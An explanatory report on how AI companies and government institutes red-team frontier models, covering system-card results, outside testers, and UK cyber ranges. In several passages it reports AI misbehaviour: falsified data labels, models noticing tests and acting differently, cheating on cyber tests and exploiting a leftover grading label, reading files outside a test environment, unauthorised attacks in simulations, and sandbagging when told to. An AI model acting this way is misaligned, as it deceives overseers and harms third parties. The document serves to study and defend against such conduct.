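# Government and company red teams for frontier AI models

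## What is a red team for a frontier model, and who can run one?

A red team is a group of people, often aided by AI, who test a system as an adversary would. AI developers took the practice from computer security, where companies pay people to break into their networks before criminals do. When the system is a powerful AI model, the team looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and for gaps in the protections the developer added. Much of this work happens before the model's release. The companies that build the models employ their own red teams and hire outside ones. Since November 2023, Britain and the United States have also set up government bodies that test models from several companies.

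### Four overlapping terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Testers often have to choose their models before anyone has measured them. For these cases, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a rough substitute based on the computing power used to train a model. The institute, which tests models itself, admits that this could miss risky systems.

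*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", a definition taken from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later rescinded. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the usual aim is coverage, meaning a view of all the ways a model could do harm. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria, and some researchers fear that part of the activity is for show. The interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) also show this lack of consensus. Staff at firms that test other companies' systems described simulating an attacker to find technical risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance. Another participant's team discussed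 only the keywords on its list and had no wider goal. A company's statement that it "red-teamed" a model therefore means little unless the company also says who tried what, and on which version.

Evaluation is a broader term than red teaming. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation running it. The AI Security Institute treats expert red teaming as one of several evaluation methods. It also runs automated question sets, gives models long computer tasks to complete on their own, and conducts "human uplift" studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the model than without it. Red teaming goes deeper than the automated tests but takes up experts' time, so the institute usually tries each scenario only once.

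An audit examines a company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues define it as a qualified party's review of an organisation's records, activities, technologies and claims, done to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A red team might find that a model writes working attack code, while an auditor would ask whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether it tested the version it sold, and whether the people who approved the release saw the results. Usage varies here too, and *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" for the whole family of assessments, including evaluations.

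### What the model can do, and whether the safeguards hold

A red team can measure what a model can do without its safeguards and, separately, whether those safeguards work. The safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that should stop the model from helping with harm.

Testers who see only the finished product cannot tell whether a model that declines a request is unable to help or merely unwilling. The AI Security Institute therefore asks companies for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, alongside the version meant for release. The underlying ability matters even when the refusals work well, because safeguards can fail later. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues add in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might leak, so they suggest testing some closed models as though the company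 were going to publish the weights.

Testing a model with its safeguards off has limits, though. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a very early version may also lack the later training that makes a model useful, so tests on it may understate what the finished product can do. Results from an early version can also be out of date by release. Testing safeguards before release can understate how well they will protect the finished product, because the monitoring and enforcement the company applies to real customers may not be running yet.

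### One test in six steps

In a harmless invented example, a small-town bakery sells a honey cake and keeps the recipe secret. An AI company worries that its new model could help an amateur copy the cake, and has trained the model to decline requests for the recipe. The company wants to know whether the model is able to give that help and whether the refusals work.

The testers begin with a threat scenario that specifies who would do the harm, how, and to whom. In this case the culprit is a home baker with an ordinary kitchen and no training, and the harm is the bakery's lost trade. The testers design the tests around these details. The AI Security Institute advises that if the feared actor is a beginner, the prompts should reflect a beginner's limited experience, and that testers could take them from recordings of real beginners.

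Testers design tasks that make the scenario measurable, such as listing the ingredients from a description of the taste, working out the quantities and explaining why a cake sank. They avoid the real recipe, because a success would release what they want to protect. Instead they use a retired cake of similar difficulty as a proxy, and must persuade pastry experts that it is a fair one. They also need a baseline group of amateurs with a search engine and no model. Before testing, they decide what result would count as alarming, say a third of the amateurs producing a cake that judges cannot tell from the original. The AI Security Institute even drafts its report before the model arrives, because an imminent release leaves little time for checking.

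The company then gives the red team access to two versions of the model, one with safeguards turned off and the one it plans to release. Its engineers explain what they already know about both.

Twenty amateurs bake with the search engine, twenty with the safeguards-off model and twenty with the release version. Meanwhile, three pastry chefs spend a week trying to get the recipe out of the release version. Some of their work follows set steps, which the AI Security Institute calls scenario-based probing. Other work starts with only a goal, "copy this cake", and the chefs choose their own steps. The testers refine their prompts and give the model tools so that they don't underestimate its ability. They also keep practice tasks separate from the scored ones, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the results.

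Judges score the cakes in a blind tasting. Experts write a marking guide for the written answers, and a second AI model can apply it at scale once its marks agree with theirs. Partial credit shows how close a failed attempt came to success. Suppose that one amateur in twenty succeeds with the search engine, nine with the safeguards-off model and two with the release version, and that one chef gets a usable recipe on the fourth day. The model clearly has the ability, and the result passes the alarm line. The refusals do not stop a patient expert. They seem to stop amateurs, although with groups this small the difference between one success and two could be chance.

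The company can't decide whether to release the model from these numbers alone. If the chef could post the recipe online, the amateurs' failures would be little reassurance. The company could strengthen the refusals, sell the model only to customers it knows, delay the release, or accept the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how bad a harm is, from risk evaluation, the decision whether to accept it. A red team supplies evidence for the analysis. In *Our First Year*, their account of the British government institute's work, Ilott and Leung write that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that companies remain responsible for the safety of their models.

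### Four kinds of tester

A lab red team works for the company that builds the model. It sees the model first and can work in areas that trade secrets or legal limits close to outsiders. Ahmad and colleagues, writing about OpenAI, say that internal teams generally make the first choices about what to test. But Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on company safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

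A paid contractor brings skills that the company lacks, or an outside perspective, but the company chooses the contractor and writes the brief. OpenAI, for instance, has used outside scientists to examine how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments.

Non-profit evaluators, such as the American organisation METR, may be funded by grants and set their own research questions, but they still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant this access through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that any outside evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to assess them leniently.

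A government hub is a state body that tests models from several companies. The first two date from the week of the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023) reported the American plan on the opening day. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed the new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). On the closing day, Britain turned a four-month-old task force into its own AI Safety Institute, which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called a "global hub".

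Both bodies changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter that the new name better matched its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 introduced classified testing. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had a key role in the voluntary programme.

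### Four choices inside "centralised" testing

A proposal to centralise red teaming in a government hub combines four choices that a country can make separately: who writes the tests, who runs them, who sees the results, and who can stop a release. Stein and colleagues similarly divide an audit into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies assess only the auditors. The comparison did not measure which arrangement catches more faults.

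Where testing is voluntary, the four kinds of tester usually line up like this:

| Tester | Who writes the tests? | Who runs them? | Who sees the results? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab red team | The company | The company | The company, which chooses what to publish | The company |
| Paid contractor | The company sets the brief; the contractor may design the tests | The contractor | The company and the contractor; the contract governs publication | The company |
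| Non-profit evaluator | The evaluator, often after talks with the company | The evaluator | The evaluator and the company; they negotiate publication | The company |
| Government hub | The hub, sometimes with contractors | The hub | The hub, the company and other parts of government; the public sees some | The company, unless the state has separate legal powers |

The last column hardly varies, so moving the tests into government does not by itself give anyone outside the company a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the American scheme of 2026, in which federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability to determine whether a system is a "covered frontier model". Companies join the review voluntarily and need no licence to release, so the decision to release a model remains theirs. The report also mentions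 that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, so a government may be able to halt a model without building that power into its testing scheme.

People who agree on the need for outside testers disagree about how to divide these choices. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that at a Stanford workshop, the evaluator Rumman Chowdhury criticised a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Scale AI, which sells testing and would gain from the arrangement, wants private evaluators to write and run the tests and the government to receive the findings. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that look inside a model, and to leave much of the rest to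 a private market under public oversight. Brundage and colleagues favour a larger role for private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone can supply the expertise and speed.

Splitting the work can make results harder to interpret. Thurnherr and colleagues note that correct interpretation often requires detailed knowledge of how the test was built. If a spy agency writes a classified test and a civilian contractor runs it, the contractor may not clearly understand what the score means.

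## How do AI companies test their own models?

A lab's red team can ask the colleagues who wrote a test what its score means. The company publishes the team's results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that is released with the model. Most public knowledge of lab red teams comes from these cards, so the companies have chosen much of the evidence about their own testing.

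### From training to release

Testing starts during training. Engineers save copies of the model at different points, called checkpoints, and testers can run the same tasks on each copy to see whether an ability or a bad habit is growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, as training went on, the model reasoned slightly more often about how it would be graded.

The next test comes before the company's own staff may use the model. An AI agent running on a developer's computers could do damage even if no customer ever uses it. OpenAI tightened its internal rules after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Astra-class models must now undergo what OpenAI calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model stays within its instructions. A period of restricted use follows before most staff can use them as coding agents. Anthropic also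 reviews models before internal deployment, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

As release approaches, the team tests several versions at once: the model with its safeguards off, the full product, and the ordinary model without the surrounding filters. Testing without the filters shows how well the model's own training holds up. A good result on one version is weak evidence about the others, so readers of a system card need to check which version produced each number.

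Companies then use risk levels to interpret the scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", for three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do research that produces better AI. In biology, a "High" model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a "Critical" model could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. Anthropic similarly distinguishes CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, for novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model at CB-1.

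At OpenAI, the findings on safeguards go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether the protections are good enough for launch. The company's leaders make the decision. The committee sees a fuller report than the public does, because the public version omits details that attackers could use.

### GPT-6 Astra, area by area

OpenAI used four sets of questions to decide whether to rate Astra High in biology. The questions test practical knowledge that a novice lacks, such as why an experiment failed, and each set has an alarm threshold based on human experts' performance. One set has 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Thirty-six experts averaged 22.1% on it, the alarm threshold was 31%, and Astra scored 55.8%. Astra also exceeded the alarm threshold on a set about errors in unpublished laboratory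 procedures, but scored below the threshold on a set about published ones.

Astra's result on the remaining set depended on how refusals were scored. The set has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%, and Astra answered 63.3% correctly. But its safety training had led it to decline many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model. That added 16 correct answers and raised the score to 90%. With three of the four thresholds crossed, OpenAI treated Astra as High. The scoring rule is cautious, but it gives credit for a refusal even when the model would have answered incorrectly. OpenAI also thinks that two of the four sets may have become too easy to be informative, and may retire them.

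For the Critical level, OpenAI reports results from a model with its safeguards off, which avoids most of that problem. The model had to predict the outcomes of biological experiments, and three of the four tasks used unpublished data. No reported score reached its threshold. The safeguards-off model scored 0.35 on one task, where the threshold was 0.60, and 0.45 on another, where it was 0.75. OpenAI concedes that such thresholds are hard to set. It based those for the three newest tasks on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the gap between score and threshold is much less certain than the decimals suggest.

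In cybersecurity tests, Astra got full marks on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component. The testers suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in its training data, so they built a new set from flaws that became public after that data ended. Astra's best success rate on the new set was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both in a laboratory. The experts could supervise for safety but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they gave Astra that version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

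Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, reported less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's leaders accepted the more alarming evidence from their own staff and rated the model Critical, even though a company might be expected to favor the milder results. This is a single case, however, and OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger safeguards, on the day it published the card.

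In the third area, Astra had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, a test that only an insider could have written. Each bug had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI places below the High level.

### What the outsiders did with Astra

Besides the UK institute, whose work needs a fuller account, several private organisations tested Astra before its release.

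| Outside tester | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, and whether the safeguards blocked the right requests | Its highest score yet on a virology test; the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
| Irregular | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 86 of 226 challenges solved, none of the hardest seven |
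| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | An estimated 8.5% success rate for attackers given 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the previous model |
| Four unnamed firms | Ways around the safeguards | None that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

Apollo Research, a group that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, had three days to test Astra. For two of them it could run tests in bulk and read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI does not say how long any other outside tester had. Apollo's headline number looks excellent compared with the previous model's, which falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. But OpenAI also published Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction,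 because the testing period was short and Astra showed in half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting that it suspected a test.

OpenAI told the four unnamed firms which layer of the safeguards had stopped each attempt, which a customer would not be told. OpenAI's own team could also read the model's reasoning and the internal rules that the safeguards enforce. One measured part of the team's automated search used computing equal to about 200,000 hours on a single data-centre chip, and the search found new ways around the cyber safeguards. The firms' results are hard to compare with the team's, because OpenAI judged the firms' findings by its own severity criteria and does not say whether the firms started before or after it had fixed what its own team found.

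Some findings led to changes. OpenAI added protections against the weaknesses its own search had found. It retired a protein test after reading transcripts in which some checkpoints had used a label left in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. Later in September, staff and outside testers attacked "dots", a long-running agent built on Astra. They found weaknesses in how it handled sensitive information and in when it asked for permission. OpenAI then rewrote the permission rules and repeated some of the attacks. OpenAI reports no changes to Astra resulting from the work of Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular.

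### What companies get from contractors and non-profits

"External" covers several different services. Often an outsider supplies the material and the company runs the test. Examples of such material are SecureBio's virology questions, the 60 questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and unpublished measurements of 411 protein variants from the company Velocity Bio. Twenty-five scientists and biosecurity specialists also spent two days advising OpenAI on which biological threats to plan for. Such help gives a company expertise it lacks, but no outsider has checked the result.

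Other outsiders put the questions to the model themselves, as SecureBio did in its second role and Irregular and Apollo did throughout. They return a score or a description of the model's behaviour, and the company decides how to interpret it.

METR can also check a company's rating of itself. Anthropic watches for the point at which AI greatly speeds up its own research. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI, and that outside testing supported this. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's next system card, reports that in early November METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the new model did not cross the threshold, but Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most of these cards, disagrees.

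An estimate of 1.9 with a top end of 3 cannot show whether the company is above or below a doubling, so Anthropic had to make a judgement under the present arrangement.

The same review raises a problem with the biology threshold. Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to work on hard research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted organisations. (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the public version, is the same model with stronger safeguards.) Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, although no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic classified the model as below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it. His complaint is fair, because without an answer nobody outside Anthropic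 can tell whether the next increase should matter.

### What the companies promise

The companies' published safety frameworks could settle such questions in advance, but they mostly don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unachievable criteria cannot fully explain the low scores.

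Stelling and colleagues gave most companies scores close to zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, which is the job of open-ended red teaming. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may well do more than it has promised. OpenAI's work with outsiders on Astra shows how much a company can do, but OpenAI could do less next time without breaking its commitments.

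The companies have kept discretion over outside testing. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for independent tests of a model's abilities when OpenAI judges that a release warrants them, and sets a similar condition for outside tests of safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy made a firmer commitment to seek outside experts' input while the company developed and ran its assessments, but left open whether it would consult them before the final decision. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, said only that the company would explore how to involve independent third parties. None of these documents guaranteed outside testers a minimum number of days or access to a particular version of the model.

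Companies also revise their frameworks. By August 2026, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, and its rules for reviewing risk reports. Anthropic at least lists those changes in one place, which answers one of Stelling and colleagues' criticisms of the industry, that outsiders often cannot tell a sensible update from a weakened promise. The wording has some legal weight because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a breach.

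### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In an unusual exchange in the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's models. These tests look for behaviour such as deception or willingness to assist misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of its own models' outer safeguards so that they would not interfere with the tests, and both published their results on 27 August.

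Neither company's models did clearly better overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made up more facts. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too easily.

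Rivals are unusual among testers because they know how to run such tests and have little reason to be lenient. Both companies also published unflattering results about themselves. But all the models were already on sale, so the exercise could not have delayed a release, and it did not cover the weapons-related abilities that trigger the companies' alarm levels. Anthropic also warned against treating the results as a strict comparison, because each company knew its own models far better than the other's and had developed its tests around them.

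### What in-house testing does well, and where it falls short

The Astra card makes a good case for the lab red team, because an outsider with three days could not have done most of its work. The team could test the model before staff could use it, when few outsiders would have had access. Its members wrote tasks based on the company's own failed experiments. They noticed when a benchmark had leaked into training and when a browser lacked its usual protections, and they could report a weakness to the engineers responsible for fixing it.

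Companies' own testers also have little time. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two smaller models on 22 September and dots a week later. Anthropic published system cards for three new generations of models between the start of September and 9 November. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its account of the alignment tests to stress that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable. Nineteen days after the release, it replaced Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had set up the original runs wrongly. Customers were already using the model when OpenAI made these changes, though neither change shows that haste caused a bad decision.

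Staff can also miss what outsiders notice. Anthropic reports that an outside partner observed Claude Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. In biology, even a very large AI company depends on other people's knowledge to decide what score would be dangerous, as the borrowed questions and surveys show.

The test results that companies publish can be incomplete. A system card may omit a product, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 did with the Pro version. More often, a card that looks complete lacks important information. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal workings suggested that it took the situation for a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong,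 cheema (2026) points out that the card gives little or no indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the good behaviour that Anthropic observed.

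## How does the UK institute test models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designs its own tests and runs them on models from several companies, whereas a system card covers one company's model and mostly reports tests which that company chose. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an AISI technical report, describes the institute as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a government ministry. AISI has no power to license a model or block a release.

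### Testing by agreement

The institute needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model. At the Bletchley summit, 11 countries and the leading AI companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release. In September 2025, AISI still described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing safeguards and dangerous abilities.

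In November 2024 the government planned to give the institute a basis in law. Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, called this a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. The agreements announced since then are still partnerships, which companies can decline.

AISI says that developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous, reproducible and tied to real risks. Companies also benefit because the testers tell them about weaknesses they can fix before launch. The institute has close links to the intelligence services. In 2024 its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

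### From a risk to a result

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses its subjects mainly by how much harm they could do. In 2024 it wrote that it also preferred areas where a government has special expertise, and avoided repeating other testers' work. It chose chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, AI agents that act with little supervision, and the strength of safeguards. It also studies effects on society, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs. This research continued after the institute changed its name in 2025, and in 2026 AISI published work on flattery by chatbots and on whether AI systems tell users they are AI when asked.

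Staff then map the steps that lead from an ability to a real harm, and write tests for as many of those steps as they can. They have found that a model's scores vary greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score in one kind doesn't reliably mean the model will score low in the others. The institute's long-term aim is to decide in advance which results would cross a threshold for each dangerous ability, but in 2024 it had only begun that work.

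To cope with tight deadlines, the institute has piloted a system in which a worrying result triggers a longer test. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report. If they suggest that a model is notably more dangerous than its predecessors, staff spend a week or two running tests adapted to that model and reading examples of its successes and failures. If the increase in danger looks large, experts red team the model for several weeks, sometimes with a study of human volunteers. This system saves experts' time, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody starts the slower ones. The institute listed this as an unsolved problem.

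The automated tests include sets of questions and "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A program can mark the challenges by checking whether the model produced the text. Longer tasks require the model to write, for example, a complete laboratory procedure. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an AI grader marks such procedures from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing. The institute had some of the procedures carried out in a real laboratory to check whether the marks were meaningful.

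For the agent tests, staff connect the model to software tools and let it work through many steps alone. The result depends partly on how much computing the testers allow. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit changed a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A failure under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. In July 2026 the institute also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so someone has to check how a model got its answer before trusting a successful result.

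Human experts probe the dangerous abilities in more depth and try to get past the safeguards. In 2026 another team tested the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their models. The institute also looks for bad behaviour that nobody asked for. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra had made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

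The institute gives the company feedback on these tests, including which attacks got past its safeguards. The results also go to the government, which can use them to decide "if, when and how to intervene", according to Ilott and Leung.

### What Inspect does

Running hundreds of tests on a new model every few weeks would be slow if each test needed its own software, so the institute wrote Inspect, a free library for building and running tests. It made the code public in April 2024. In the bakery example, Inspect could put each question about the cake to several models, let them use a search tool, continue the conversation over many turns, and have another model mark the answers. The testers would still have to write the questions and the marking guide.

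In November 2024 the institute added dozens of ready-made tests to Inspect. Other governments and some leading AI developers were using it by then, according to Ilott and Leung. Later additions include a toolkit for isolating AI agents from other computers and Inspect Scout, a program that helps testers read the long records that agents produce.

Anyone can now check how Inspect handles a test, and two organisations that use it can compare their methods more easily. But the institute keeps its most sensitive tasks private, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the tests that matter most for security.

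### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. That year they published joint evaluations of two models they had tested before release. The evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 19 November, and the evaluation of OpenAI's o1 appeared on 18 December.

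These may not have been the only joint tests. Six days before the Claude evaluation appeared, Ilott and Leung wrote that the two governments had already conducted several. The partnership continued after both bodies changed their names. In July 2026 they published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it behind the leading American closed models in cyber ability. (A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private.)

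### Two years of results

The institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. By then it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The report uses the results to show how fast the best models have improved:

| Area | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
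| Simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers | 5%, 2023 | 60% |
| Biology questions, compared with experts who have PhDs | 40% below the experts, 2022 | 60% above them |

A model that beat the experts by 60% on the biology questions would still have got many answers wrong, because the experts averaged only 38% and the model would have scored about 61%. In a different study, people without a scientific background tried to write a procedure for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. This result comes closer to measuring real danger, although people who can write a procedure may not be able to carry it out.

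Safeguards had improved too, though unevenly. The institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. Some models could deliberately do badly on a test when testers told them to, but the institute had no evidence of models doing this unprompted.

Some of these figures are now out of date. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could finish on their own was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, AISI wrote that this length was doubling faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

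### The cyber ranges, from April to December 2026

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. The best-known of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute usually gives each model ten attempts.

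Before April 2026, no model had finished all 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15.6 on average and 22 in its best attempt. Claude Mythos Preview then became the first to finish, in three of its ten attempts. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, the blogger Bowley (2026) estimated that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500 in computing, while a human expert would charge $1,750 to $2,625 and succeed every time. He assumed 14 hours of human work. With the institute's estimate of 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model.

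OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the institute's 32-step hack. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as evidence that the gains were not limited to one family of models. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, while Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six. With so few attempts, chance could explain even the difference between three and six. But the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system which no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts.

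The institute meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In the earlier ranges, the builders had left a weak route for the model to discover, but they left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find one they had not planned.

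AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used those figures, but a typical run took three times as long. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months that people had needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has published how long human attackers would take.

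The institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer. Both Astra models did original security research during the attacks, forming hypotheses, testing them, and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before.

The conditions helped the models in several ways. OpenAI had provided versions without the cyber safeguards that protect the public product, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated defences but no security staff to spot and respond to an intruder. Because of a setup mistake, the models also began with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started out like an attacker who already has a foothold. The next version of the range will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

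Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so a model has less to search but also fewer ways in. Internet access was off throughout, unlike in a July test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute thinks the models can probably do more than these results show, and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

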